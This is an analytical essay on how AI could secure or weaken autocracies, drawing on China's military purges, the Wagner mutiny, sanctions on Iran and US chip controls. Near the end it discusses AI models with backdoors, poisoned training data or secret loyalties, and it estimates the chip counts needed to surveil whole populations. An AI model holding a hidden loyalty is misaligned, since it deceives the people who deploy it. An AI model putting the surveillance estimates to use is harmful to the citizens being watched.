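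Xinhua's account of the charges against Zhang Youxia doesn't mention spying, leaks or foreign contacts. But in January the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with a closed briefing on the case, that he was accused of leaking nuclear secrets to the United States. The claim may be false, or the party may not want to admit that its most senior general helped an enemy. The word "disloyal" is vague enough to fit either possibility. Even if the claim is false, it may have been useful, since accusing a general of foreign contact is a good way to discourage his friends from defending him.

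*China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) reports that only two of the commission's seven seats were filled by early November. Xi holds one. The other belongs to General Zhang Shengmin, who led the purges, according to a New York Times report cited in *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026). ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that Zhang, the only general left on the commission, joined the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, in October.

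### Do purges show that surveillance works?

Surveillance may find disloyal insiders before they can act. Zhang Youxia was the second most powerful man in the military, yet as far as outsiders know, no unit moved to protect him. Fear of surveillance may have kept his friends from organising resistance.

Nobody has published how the investigators built their case against Zhang Youxia. Evidence of bribery can come from bank records or arrested subordinates, and in an army where corruption is common, an investigation of almost any general might find some. If the charges are true, Zhang took very large bribes while serving in one of the most closely watched jobs in China, and either surveillance missed this or Xi tolerated it until he had another reason to act.

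The other interpretation is that surveillance can't produce trust. It can record whom a general meets and what he says on the phone, but Xi needs to know what that general would do in a future crisis. A general who knows he is being watched will also be careful to sound loyal, so his words become weaker evidence of his loyalty.

Spies are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a million officials have access to secrets and 100 of them are spies. A system that flags 90% of spies and 1% of loyal officials would flag 90 spies and about 10,000 innocent people. Punishing everyone flagged would do the government far more damage than most spies could, and investigating them all would take a lot of investigators the ruler trusted. If AI cut the false alarms to 0.01% of loyal officials, about half the people flagged would be spies. But such a system would be hard to train, because there are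 few confirmed spies to learn from and some officials the regime has punished for disloyalty were probably innocent.

The second interpretation explains more of the pattern. The purges have gone on for years and have reached one of Xi's allies. If surveillance had given him confidence in his generals, he would presumably need fewer purges. But a very suspicious ruler can still be very secure, particularly if everyone else is too frightened to plot.

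### Suspicion as a cost of subversion

Much of the damage falls on the army. In August many senior posts appeared to have only acting or unconfirmed officers, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). By November, observers were identifying the new heads of China's regional commands from their insignia and where they sat at a meeting in Beijing, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026). Officers who have seen a superior purged for forming a clique have good reason to avoid the close ties with colleagues that armies depend on. They also have reason to avoid foreigners, including the American officers they would need to talk to in a crisis.

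A foreign power could benefit from this suspicion without recruiting anyone. The CIA's claim to have new sources takes almost no effort to make, and Beijing can't easily check it. Chinese investigators have to take it seriously, and each search for spies that don't exist uses up time and may ruin the careers of some loyal officials. A more aggressive service could forge evidence that a capable general was in contact with it.

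No public evidence shows that the CIA caused any of these purges, and the official who spoke to CBS News declined to link the video directly to the upheaval in the military. Xi had plenty of domestic reasons to remove powerful generals. Spreading suspicion is also risky for the foreign power, because frightened generals are less likely to tell a ruler that a war would go badly. Washington wouldn't want Xi to hear only good news about an invasion of Taiwan.

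Suspicion damages intelligence services too. When the CIA's informants started to vanish, the agency had to consider that one of its own people might be betraying them. China could probably have made that investigation longer and more painful by planting evidence against loyal CIA officers.

### Fewer insiders with more access

Replacing officials with AI would solve part of Xi's problem. A recruitment video that appeals to an official's worries about his daughter would not work on software. The regime would also have fewer officials to watch, and it could rely less on someone like Zhang Shengmin to decide which of his colleagues were disloyal.

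How much this would help depends on what the remaining people can do. Suppose a foreign service has a 1% chance of recruiting any given insider. It would almost certainly recruit at least one out of 1,000, but would have only about a 10% chance of recruiting any out of ten. Each of the ten, however, would probably have far more access. An informant among 1,000 officials might know one department's plans, while one of ten administrators might be able to copy all the security system's data or change what it flags.

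A foreign service would also concentrate its efforts on those ten. If this raised its chance with each to 10%, it would have about a 65% chance of recruiting at least one. The regime could respond by watching them constantly, paying them well, forbidding them to travel and requiring several of them to approve any important change. These measures would probably help, but people who can never leave their jobs or talk freely may come to resent the ruler, and a few of them would know exactly how the surveillance worked. Removing the last ten people would eliminate this vulnerability only if the AI itself were trustworthy.

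Officials who lost their jobs to AI would also take their knowledge with them. Some investigators believed that Lee, the former CIA officer, had become disgruntled. A regime that dismissed thousands of officials would give foreign services many similar people to approach, although their knowledge would gradually go out of date.

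## The Wagner mutiny of 2023 and elite splits in a nuclear power

A commander with his own troops can go further than an informant who tells a foreign power where a ruler sleeps, because he can march on the capital. Yevgeny Prigozhin tried this in Russia on 23–24 June 2023. He owned the Wagner Group, a mercenary company fighting for Russia in Ukraine, and his men got to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow before he accepted a deal and turned back. The United States knew beforehand that he was planning something, and it made a deliberate effort not to get involved.

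### The quarrel and the march

Prigozhin had Kremlin catering contracts and had long known Vladimir Putin, but he held no official post. By his own count he lost 20,000 men in the battle for Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. He blamed the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, for his shortage of ammunition. Putin let the quarrel continue for months. According to a New York Times report in the Deccan Herald, American officials thought the feud was real but also useful to Putin, who had privately criticised his commanders for being too passive.

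On 10 June the defence ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have put Wagner under Shoigu. Prigozhin refused. Western officials later told the Wall Street Journal that he had planned to seize Shoigu and Gerasimov while they were visiting southern Russia, but that the FSB found out two days ahead and he had to improvise.

Wagner took the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don almost unopposed, and a column of a few thousand men drove north. The air force attacked the column and lost several aircraft, and at least 13 servicemen died. Local officials dug up the motorway. The FSB raided Wagner's offices, and British intelligence reportedly found that Russian agencies had threatened the families of its leaders. Chechen fighters set out for Rostov but by most accounts never fought.

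Hardly anyone joined Prigozhin. General Sergei Surovikin, who had known about the plan according to American officials, appeared in a video urging Wagner to stop. Putin called the mutiny treason and refused to speak to Prigozhin. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus then brokered a deal under which Wagner withdrew, Russia dropped the charges and Prigozhin could move to Belarus. Two months after the mutiny began, Prigozhin died when his plane exploded.

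Most Russian soldiers and security officers waited while the mutiny unfolded. According to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal, intelligence officials took the lack of resistance in Rostov as a sign that Prigozhin had some support in the army and security services. But officers who had no orders, or who wanted to see who would win, would have behaved in much the same way as his supporters. William Burns, then CIA director, said that Russia's security services, military and decision-makers appeared "adrift" for 36 hours, according to Michigan Public's *CIA chief* (2023).

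Surveillance doesn't seem to have been the main problem. American agencies believed that Putin had learned of the plot more than a day in advance, and they guessed that rivalries and poor coordination had kept him from acting. Sources told the Russian news site Meduza that Kremlin officials had discussed Prigozhin in meetings and concluded that there was no risk of an armed revolt.

### What foreign governments knew

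American spy agencies picked up signs of the plot in mid-June and briefed senior officials on 21 June. The US had published intelligence before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to try to deter it, but this time it kept quiet. Officials feared that if they spoke up, Putin would accuse them of organising a coup, and they had little interest in saving him from an embarrassing split. A senior Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that he didn't know of any American warning to Kyiv, though Ukrainian officers had independently come to suspect something similar.

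Prigozhin also had his own contacts with a foreign power. American intelligence documents leaked on Discord described his phone calls with Ukraine's military intelligence service, the HUR, and his meetings with its officers in Africa. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Wagner chief offered to give Russian troop locations to Ukraine, leak says*, he offered in late January 2023 to reveal Russian troop positions if Ukraine pulled back from around Bakhmut. Two Ukrainian officials confirmed he had spoken to the HUR. One said he had made the offer more than once and Kyiv had rejected it because nobody trusted him.

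The contacts may have been a trick, or Prigozhin may have been trying to save his own men at the army's expense. Russia dismissed the report, according to Stars and Stripes' *Russia dismisses report that Wagner boss offered to reveal troop positions* (2023), and Prigozhin joked that he and Ukraine's intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, "are still in Africa". None of this shows that Ukraine encouraged the mutiny. But the documents show that such a channel is dangerous for the insider, because Budanov expected Moscow to use the talks to make Prigozhin look like a Ukrainian agent.

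Once the march began, Washington tried hard to look uninvolved. Joe Biden said that he and his allies had agreed to give Putin "no excuse" to blame the West, CBS News reports. American diplomats told Moscow that they regarded the mutiny as a domestic matter, and Burns called his Russian counterpart, Sergei Naryshkin. Naryshkin confirmed the call but said the mutiny was more of a pretext for it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Spy Chief Confirms Call With CIA Counterpart* (2023). Western officials also asked Ukraine not to strike inside Russia during the mutiny, a message one official summed up as "Don't rock the boat," according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *CNN* (2023).

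*Biden denies any U.S. or NATO involvement in Wagner rebellion* (Kim, Madhani and Knickmeyer, 2023) reports that Putin blamed Kyiv and "their Western patrons" anyway, at least for hoping that the mutiny would succeed. Friendly governments gave him little more than verbal support. China and North Korea expressed support, and an American official said that the events had unsettled China's leaders. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a senior Russian official had asked Kazakhstan for troops in case the army failed, and that Kazakhstan's president had refused.

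### How nuclear weapons limited the response

A mutiny in almost any hostile country would have raised worries about blame, but Russia's nuclear arsenal added two larger fears. A civil war might leave nobody clearly in control of the weapons, or leave them with Prigozhin, whom American officials considered brutal and unpredictable. Putin might also use nuclear weapons if he felt cornered. American officials had concluded by late 2022 that Russia might consider nuclear use in response to "existential threats to the Russian state", according to ABC 17 News' *US prepared 'rigorously' for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*. Stars and Stripes (2023) describes similar worries about Ukrainian attacks on Russian soil, some of which Kyiv called off after somebody interceded.

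In *A World Transformed and the Role of Intelligence*, a lecture given a week after the mutiny, Burns (2023) said that the United States would have no part in it, but he also called Russian disaffection with the war a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" for the CIA to recruit. Nuclear weapons seem to have discouraged Washington from helping to push Putin out, but they didn't stop it from recruiting the people around him or lead it to warn him.

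Venezuela and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and both lost their rulers to foreign attacks in early 2026. Two cases can't show that nuclear weapons made the difference, since Russia also has a much bigger army and a more important place in world politics. But other rulers may still conclude that nuclear weapons would protect them. An AI-secured regime could even strengthen the deterrent by putting its nuclear weapons and its internal security forces under the same command credentials, so that anyone who helped a faction steal the credentials would also be helping it take control of the nuclear weapons. That would be very dangerous, because an ordinary power struggle would become a nuclear crisis, and a foreign state might feel it had to intervene to stop the worse faction from winning.

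### Coup-proofing and the guardianship dilemma

Rulers have long tried to prevent mutinies by dividing their armed forces. James Quinlivan's 1999 study of coup-proofing in the Middle East is the standard account. The usual methods are to recruit from families or groups that depend on the ruler, build a second army beside the regular one, and have several security agencies watch each other. The second army only has to hold the capital long enough to make officers elsewhere doubt the coup will work, so it can be useful even if it couldn't defeat the regular army.

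Russia has an army, a national guard, the FSB, a presidential protection service and Chechen units with their own leader. In 2023 it also had Wagner, which served as a counterweight to the army, whether or not Putin intended it to, and then mutinied. The other forces may have helped Putin by making it hard for any general to know who would follow him, but they were also slow to act together.

Coup-proofing is a response to what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma: a force strong enough to protect the ruler is strong enough to remove him. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that a serious external threat doesn't necessarily make coups more likely, even though the ruler must build a stronger army to meet it. A general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies, so he has to defeat the ruler and then the external threat. If the threat is grave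 enough, seizing power isn't worth it.

In their model, the general's chance of winning any fight is his strength (resources multiplied by competence) divided by the combined strength of both sides. Let *s* be his chance of winning the coup and *w* his chance of then beating the external enemy. Being ruler is worth 1, his present position is worth *b*, and attempting a coup costs him *c*. Loyalty is worth *bw* and a coup is worth *sw* − *c*, so he rebels when

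*w*(*s* − *b*) > *c*.

Suppose the general's army is three times as strong as the ruler's own guard, which gives him a 75% chance of winning a coup. Let *b* be 0.4 and *c* be 0.1. If the external enemy is as strong as the guard, he would also beat it 75% of the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.30 and a coup about 0.46, so he rebels. If the enemy is nine times as strong as the guard, he would beat it 25% of the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.10 and a coup about 0.09, so he stays loyal.

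A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can adjust the general's resources and rewards to keep him loyal, though this sometimes leaves the army weaker. This is harder when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If the ruler prepares for a small threat, the army is loyal but may lose to a large one. If he prepares for a large threat, he still limits the army somewhat for fear of a coup, but gives it enough resources to be dangerous to him if the threat turns out to be small.

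The Wagner mutiny partly fits this model. The order of 10 June sharply reduced *b*, because Prigozhin was about to lose his army and his influence. On the day he rebelled, he said publicly that the official reasons for the invasion were false and that Ukraine had not been about to attack Russia. That may have been only propaganda, but under the model, we would expect such a statement from a rebel who thinks the external threat is smaller than his ruler says.

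Under the model, a foreign power could also subvert a regime quietly by privately assuring a general that it wouldn't attack while he was busy taking the capital, though McMahon and Slantchev don't discuss this. The assurance would raise his estimate of *w* without the ruler knowing. Open threats to destroy the country would lower it and give generals a reason to stand by their ruler. By this logic, Western restraint in June 2023 made things slightly easier for the mutineers, even though Washington wasn't trying to help them.

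An army can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the ruler. In his theory, a competent army defends the ruler only against radical outsiders who threaten the whole elite. Prigozhin said he wanted only Shoigu and Gerasimov gone, so the officers in Rostov could expect to keep their jobs whoever won, much as Maduro's ministers could.

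### The Kremlin since the mutiny

Putin moved Shoigu out of the defence ministry in May 2024, nearly a year after Prigozhin demanded it, and made him secretary of the Security Council. In 2026 he enlarged the central administration of the Federal Protective Service, which guards him, for the fourth time since the invasion, according to B92's *Panika u Kremlju*. naTemat's *Coś dziwnego dzieje się w otoczeniu Putina* puts the increase at 27 people and connects it with rumours of an assassination plot. So small an increase is poor evidence of panic, but the temporary shutdown of his security cameras after Khamenei's death is a better sign that his guards take foreign penetration seriously.

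Claims about the elite's mood need more caution. UNITED24 Media's *What Happens When Putin's Inner Circle Becomes Too Powerful?* describes Putin reshaping his inner circle while the FSB gains power, but UNITED24 is a Ukrainian outlet with an interest in making Moscow look unstable. Pertsev, in *Fear and Rumors in the Kremlin* (October 2026), asks whether insider talk from Russia's elite is worth listening to. The Robert Lansing Institute's *Putin's Trap*, published the same month, argues that Putin's efforts to protect himself, including eliminating rival centres of power and refusing to settle the succession, may make his regime more vulnerable in the long run. It is an opinion piece, but its point about succession agrees with Frantz and Stein's finding that clear rules lower the risk of coups.

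### Who could defect from an automated army

Machines guarding the Rostov headquarters would have followed their orders to fight Wagner or let it in, without waiting to see who was winning. A few thousand men driving up one motorway would have been an easy target for armed drones. But someone would have had to order the attack, and in June 2023 much of the hesitation was probably at the top. A ruler could authorise the machines in advance to attack mutineers without asking him. But a foreign power that could fake the signs of a mutiny might then get the regime to destroy loyal units.

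Automation could also help the mutineer. Many of Prigozhin's men hadn't known about the plan and weren't sure which side to join, and the state could threaten their families or offer them pardons. If Wagner had consisted of machines that obeyed only Prigozhin, none of this would have mattered, and Lukashenko would have had to persuade only Prigozhin.

The few insiders left in an automated army would have different kinds of power over it. Commanders decide what the machines do, engineers can change which orders the machines accept as valid, perhaps across the whole force in a single update, and key-holders can approve or block an order. A colonel who defects from a human army brings over a regiment at most, while one engineer might bring over the whole automated force or switch it off. Paine's second kind of disloyalty would also still be possible. A technician who is slow to repair a failed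 network during an attack does roughly what the Rostov garrison did, and it would be hard to prove afterwards that the delay was deliberate.

Fighting a war makes it harder to keep this group small. An enemy will jam communications, so forces at the front have to keep working when they can't reach the capital. The ruler can either give field commanders independent authority over their machines, which risks creating another Prigozhin, or let the machines decide for themselves. An AI general might solve the guardianship dilemma, because it could be competent without wanting the ruler's job, but the ruler would have to be sure that nobody had given it a secret loyalty.

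The 10 June order also gives some idea of how dangerous the changeover could be. If a decree required every commander to hand his drones to a central system by a fixed date, some commanders would see it much as Prigozhin saw the contract deadline. Foreign intelligence services would also learn from the decree which commanders to approach, and by when.

### One command system or several

A ruler could apply coup-proofing to machines by dividing them among rival command systems with separate staff and software. Suppose a hostile power has a 10% chance of gaining control of any one system. With a single system, the ruler has a 10% chance of losing his whole force. Dividing the force equally among three independent systems makes an overthrow less likely, because the attacker has only about a 3% chance of gaining at least two of them, and so most of the force. But the attacker's chance of gaining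 at least one rises to 27%, which increases the risk of a battle in the capital.

Most rulers would probably accept that trade, since they could survive a battle. But the 3% figure holds only if the systems fail independently. If all three use the same AI model, the same chips or engineers who trained together, one flaw could compromise all three, and the ruler would still have to coordinate three systems while getting little of the protection. A poorer country that has to buy its AI abroad may not find three good suppliers that are unconnected to each other.

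Rival systems would also need rules about when to fire on each other. In June 2023, people were slow and reluctant to fight, which left most of a day for negotiation, and the mutiny ended with few deaths. Automated forces might start fighting within minutes, before anyone could mediate as Belarus's president did in 2023, and a foreign power could trigger the fighting by making one system appear to attack another.

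## Economic pressure on Iran and controls on AI chips for China

A foreign power that can't find a commander willing to lead a coup can still try to ruin the economy that funds his pay. Iran is the harshest recent test of this. Sanctions helped bring down its currency in late 2025, which set off the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. The regime ended them within about three weeks by killing thousands of people. An AI-secured regime would probably have even less to fear from protests over economic hardship. But it would need chips, electricity and spare parts, and the United States is already trying to keep advanced chips from China.

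### From the return of UN sanctions to the January uprising

The United Nations suspended its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran International reports that they came back into force on 27 September 2025, a month after European powers triggered the deal's "snapback" mechanism. The renewed sanctions froze Iranian assets abroad and halted arms deals.

Iran's economy was already in trouble, partly because of separate American sanctions. According to International Monetary Fund figures cited by DW, inflation was 32.5% in 2024 and an estimated 42.4% in 2025. By December 2025, food cost 72% more and medical goods 50% more than a year earlier. A dollar cost about 1.45 million rials at the end of the year and a record 1.5 million on 6 January.

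The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took credit for this. He told a Senate committee in February that Washington had created a dollar shortage in Iran, that a large bank had then failed, and that the central bank had printed money, which made the rial collapse. Bessent had an interest in making his policy look effective, and Iran's budget deficits and mismanagement also weakened the rial. But the mechanism he described is plausible, because a country short of dollars has to pay more of its own currency for imports.

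On 28 December merchants in Tehran's markets closed their shops in protest. *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), a British government compilation of press and human rights reports, describes how the protests spread to about 200 towns and cities in all 31 provinces and turned against the regime. They peaked on 8 January. That day the government cut off the internet and telephones, and over two nights its forces shot large numbers of people. By 14 January the protests had almost stopped.

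Nobody knows how many people died. Mekay (2026), in *Iran’s economic crisis fuels mass protests as US tensions grow*, reports that an Iranian state body gave a preliminary toll of 3,117. By 5 February the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) had confirmed 7,015 deaths and was examining another 11,744 cases. Estimates citing local health officials ran from 30,000 to 36,500, and one human rights group put the toll at 43,000 or more. HRANA's count of confirmed deaths is probably the safest minimum. Even the official figure is far above the 540 to 600 deaths Iran International gives for the 2022–2023 protests, and about twice its highest estimate for the 2019 protests. Amnesty International's *What happened at the protests in Iran* (2026) calls January the deadliest period of repression in the organization's decades of research on Iran.

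The blackout makes it hard to narrow this range. On 17 January internet traffic was still about 2% of normal. The government relaxed the shutdown at the end of the month but kept severe restrictions. The war prolonged the disruption, which lasted until 26 May. Some Iranians used Starlink satellite terminals, which are illegal in Iran, and the authorities jammed and confiscated them.

### Why the regime held

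The protesters' main problem was that the security forces kept obeying orders. In Romania in 1989, the army refused to go on using force and Ceaușescu fell within days. Iran had perhaps 800,000 to 900,000 police, Basij and Revolutionary Guards ground troops, and there is little sign that many of them refused. Some had presumably lost much of the value of their pay to inflation, but they may also have expected revenge if the regime fell.

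The protesters also had no leadership inside the country that could negotiate with officers or promise them safety. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, called for the demonstrations of 8 January, but he couldn't protect officers who changed sides. The blackout made it hard for people in one city to learn whether people elsewhere were still protesting. Officials described the unrest as a continuation of the June 2025 war with Israel, which gave their forces a reason to treat protesters as enemies.

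Iran's economic collapse had caused the protests, and shutting off the internet harmed the economy further. HRANA reported that holders of business permits could go online for about 20 minutes a day, under supervision, at chambers of commerce. A government with better AI might have kept the network running and blocked only the people it considered dangerous, so automation could make a crackdown cheaper as well as more reliable.

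For two nights in January, Iran's forces obeyed orders to kill protesters, roughly as automated forces would have. The uprising is therefore a better guide than Romania to how economic pressure would affect an AI-secured regime. It suggests that hardship can cause mass protests without threatening the ruler if his forces obey. The comparison is weaker over longer periods, because human forces need wages and may eventually tire of killing their neighbours.

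The uprising may still have weakened the regime indirectly. According to *Country bulletin Iran*, the authorities halted the executions of more than 800 protesters after the United States threatened to intervene. The United States and Israel attacked seven weeks after the protests peaked, though it is unclear how much the uprising influenced their decision to attack.

Iran's economy has become much worse since then. *Iran's Rial Hits Record Low as Protesters Reject War* (Mahoutchi, 2026) reports that the dollar passed 2.83 million rials on 24 November 2026, so the rial had lost almost half its January value. The article comes from an exiled opposition group, but *Iran's deepening economic crisis raises fears of renewed protests* (Deeb, 2026) also reports record lows, as well as spreading power cuts. New protests began in mid-November, and the regime has so far survived these too.

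### What sanctions do to autocrats

Research covering many countries is somewhat more encouraging for governments that use sanctions than the case of Iran. *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?* (Marinov, 2005) compared leaders in many countries over time and found that economic pressure makes them more likely to lose office. Marinov argues that sanctions can change a leader's policies only if they threaten his position.

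Sanctions can raise an autocrat's risk of losing power and still leave it low. Suppose he normally has a 6% chance of losing power each year, and sanctions raise this by half, to 9%. His chance of lasting five years would fall from 73% to 62%. That effect would be large enough to worry him and to show up in data on many leaders, but a foreign government that expected sanctions to remove him within five years would usually be wrong.

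The effect of sanctions is also hard to separate from the reasons for imposing them. *How Authoritarian Regimes Counter International Sanctions Pressure* (von Soest, 2023) points out that authoritarian governments are prime targets of international pressure. Foreign governments may choose those that already look unstable. *Dealing with Tyranny* (Escribà-Folch and Wright, 2010) tried to correct for this selection in studying authoritarian regimes between 1960 and 1997. It found that sanctions made personalist dictators more likely to lose power, including through coups, but had little effect on the leaders of single-party and military regimes.

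Their explanation is that personalist rulers depend more on foreign aid and income from natural resources, which they pass on to supporters. Single-party and military regimes are better at collecting taxes, so under sanctions they can tax more and shift spending towards repression and buying support. Iran's government seems to have tried something similar. While prices were soaring in late 2025, Iranian media reported that it planned to raise taxes in March 2026.

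Two rulers can respond differently to the same loss of income, depending on how much they must pay their supporters. Suppose each has an income of 100, and sanctions take away 40. The first needs 30 to pay his security forces and supporters. He can keep paying them in full and cut spending on everyone else from 70 to 30, which is terrible for the public but leaves his own position fairly safe. The second needs 80 for his supporters. Even if he spends nothing on the public, he is 20 short, and some of his supporters have a new reason to listen to a rival.

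Oil can protect a ruler from economic pressure or expose him to it. It brings in money without taxes, so he can tolerate a poor and angry population. But it usually leaves through a few ports and pipelines, so a foreign navy may be able to cut off most of his income at once. Much depends on whether somebody will still buy the oil and get it out of the country. Saddam Hussein, a personalist ruler with a great deal of oil, lasted more than twelve years under UN sanctions and fell only when a foreign army invaded.

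Sanctions can also target the ruler's supporters, by freezing their bank accounts or banning them from travelling. But if the ruler can easily move money from the public to a sanctioned minister, he can compensate the minister, who may then depend on him even more. The ruler can also change how much power he delegates to elites, a choice that *Targeted Sanctions Against Authoritarian Elites* (2026) models formally. Automation would make it much easier for him to delegate less.

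AI-secured rulers are probably not unusually vulnerable to sanctions, even though automated force pushes a government towards personalism and Escribà-Folch and Wright found that personalist rulers are more vulnerable. Personalist rulers are vulnerable because they have to keep paying supporters who could turn on them, and an AI-secured ruler would have fewer supporters to pay. In the budget above, replacing most of his supporters with machines might cut the second ruler's costs from 80 to 20. He would then easily survive the loss of 40, as long as he could still buy whatever the machines needed.

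### Would an automated economy make rulers immune?

Most governments today need their people to work. A ruler who starves his population loses taxes, soldiers and skilled workers, and a strike cuts his income immediately. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that advanced AI could remove this incentive to treat people well. They compare this to the "resource curse" of some oil states, whose governments get their money from oil and so have less reason to invest in their citizens. If AI and robots did most of the work, a ruler could let his people become very poor without losing much revenue.

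If they are right, sanctions that work by making the public suffer would become useless and cruel. The ruler wouldn't need the public's labour, and his machines could put down its protests. Marinov already warned that sanctions impose "real and sizeable costs for those caught in the middle". That harm is harder to justify if the people who suffer it have no influence over their government.

A ruler who can ignore the public could still be vulnerable to sanctions, because an automated economy would run on data centres, power stations, robots and factories, and few countries can build all of these alone. Foreign suppliers could put pressure on the ruler by refusing to sell, as workers once could by striking. Sanctions would then work best if they targeted parts that the ruler's machines needed instead of trying to impoverish the population.

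Such an embargo would usually take a long time to work. Chips keep running after exports stop, unless the supplier can switch them off. Suppose a tenth of a country's remaining chips fail each year and it can't replace any. If the regime needs half of its original chips to run the economy and its security forces, it can carry on for more than six years. If it gives up running the economy and needs only a twentieth for security, it can last about 28 years. Its equipment would be badly outdated by then, but that may matter less for controlling civilians than for competing with other states.

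Robots and drones need replacing sooner, because their motors and batteries wear out and people may shoot at them. Sanctions on parts would hurt most during a long revolt, when the regime was losing machines every week. But a determined government can get many parts through smugglers and front companies. Iran built a large drone industry under decades of sanctions, with many foreign components.

### The American rule on remote access to chips

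The best current example of foreigners trying to restrict a regime's access to computing is China. The United States had limited sales of its best AI chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop such workarounds (BIS 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its main parts. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have parent firms, in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared that buyers would divert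 chips, although many American-owned companies are exempt. The rule also makes it harder for less trusted chip designers to have advanced chips made.

The loss could be serious for Chinese AI companies because China has much less computing power at home than the United States, although estimates of the gap are rough. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their global dataset as of March 2025, and China had 15%. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers and counted machines by location, so China's share excluded what Chinese companies rented abroad.

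Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, produces far fewer of them than its American rival Nvidia, and its chips generally use more energy for the same work. But Chinese companies already run AI models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Running a trained model is easier than training a new one, and it is most of what a police force would need.

The controls thus partly support the view that automation makes rulers dependent on foreign suppliers. They probably slow China's AI companies, but they also give Beijing a strong reason to build its own chips, and China has the money and engineers to try. Most other autocracies don't, so they would have to buy from China instead, which would shift some of their vulnerability from Washington to Beijing.

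### How much computing internal security needs

BIS justifies the rule on grounds of American national security, and discussions such as Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026) concentrate on industry and competition with China. Washington didn't design the rule to weaken the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power. The rule is also unlikely to interfere directly with Chinese policing, since a security ministry probably wouldn't keep its informants' files in a rented data centre in Malaysia. It could affect policing indirectly if a company trained a model abroad that the police then used in China.

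Watching a population also takes little computing. Moscow has about 300,000 cameras. If software in a city with that many examined five frames a second from each camera, and each frame took 100 billion calculations, the total would be 150 quadrillion calculations a second. An Nvidia H100, an advanced chip introduced in 2022, might manage 300 trillion a second in practice, so about 500 would be enough. Cameras that analyse their own video would reduce the number further.

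Reading messages also takes few chips if the model is small. Suppose each of China's 1.4 billion people sends 50 messages a day, each about 30 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A model with 10 billion parameters needs roughly 20 billion calculations per token. Screening every message would take about 1,600 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a large AI data centre holds. Screening the messages of Iran's 90 million people would take about 100. Iran could therefore cover a Moscow-sized camera network and its population's messages with about 600 chips, or 75 servers of eight chips each, which would not be very hard to smuggle.

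These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and they leave out storage, networks and the work of connecting databases. But many governments could obtain even 6,000 chips. Power cuts wouldn't do much to stop the surveillance either. At around 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 600 chips would use about one megawatt, and the cameras perhaps three more. Iran's power stations can produce tens of thousands of megawatts, so the government could keep the surveillance running even while ordinary people had no electricity. Local outages might still disable some cameras that had no backup supply.

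Controls on chips might delay a much more ambitious surveillance system that tried to analyze everyone carefully. Finnveden and colleagues imagined a loyal AI watching each person. If each watcher were a model that used 100 billion parameters for each token and continuously produced 50 tokens a second, China would need about 47 million H100s. A government could avoid needing most of these chips by watching only suspicious people or by running the watchers for a few minutes a day.

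Controls could also leave a regime with weaker AI than its rivals have, which matters more against foreign intelligence services than against protesters. An old model may be good enough to recognise faces in a crowd but miss an intruder who uses a newer model to break into the cameras. Iran had a milder version of this problem when sanctions left its surveillance systems with outdated equipment and pirated software. Export controls may therefore make it easier for other states to spy on a regime, while doing little to limit its surveillance of its own people.

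## Backdoors, secret loyalties and supplier control in a regime's AI systems

AI that secretly serves someone else is a bigger problem for a ruler than AI that misses an intruder. Human disloyalty usually spreads slowly, because a foreign service that has recruited one colonel still has to recruit the next. Copies of an AI model are identical, so whoever corrupts the model corrupts the police, army and analysts that use it all at once. If a ruler has 1,000 officers who each have a 5% chance of betraying him, he should expect about 50 traitors, which he can probably survive. If he replaces them with 1,000 copies of a model that has a 5% chance of being corrupt, probably none will be corrupt, but there is a 5% chance that all of them will be.

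Outsiders could gain power over a regime's AI by withdrawing a service it depends on, hiding a function in its chips, poisoning the data its models learn from, or giving a model a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or state against its apparent owner. Microsoft has withdrawn services from a military unit, and researchers have produced poisoned models and secretly loyal ones in experiments. Hidden shut-off functions in AI chips are only suspected.

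### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit that also worked on Tehran's cameras, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit began doing this in 2022 because it couldn't store a whole population's calls itself, according to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. On 25 September Microsoft cut the unit off from some of its cloud storage and AI services.

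Microsoft did this without reading the unit's files. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had used only the company's own business records, and that the Guardian's sources had known things the company couldn't see. A supplier can therefore turn off a service even if it doesn't know what the customer is doing with it.

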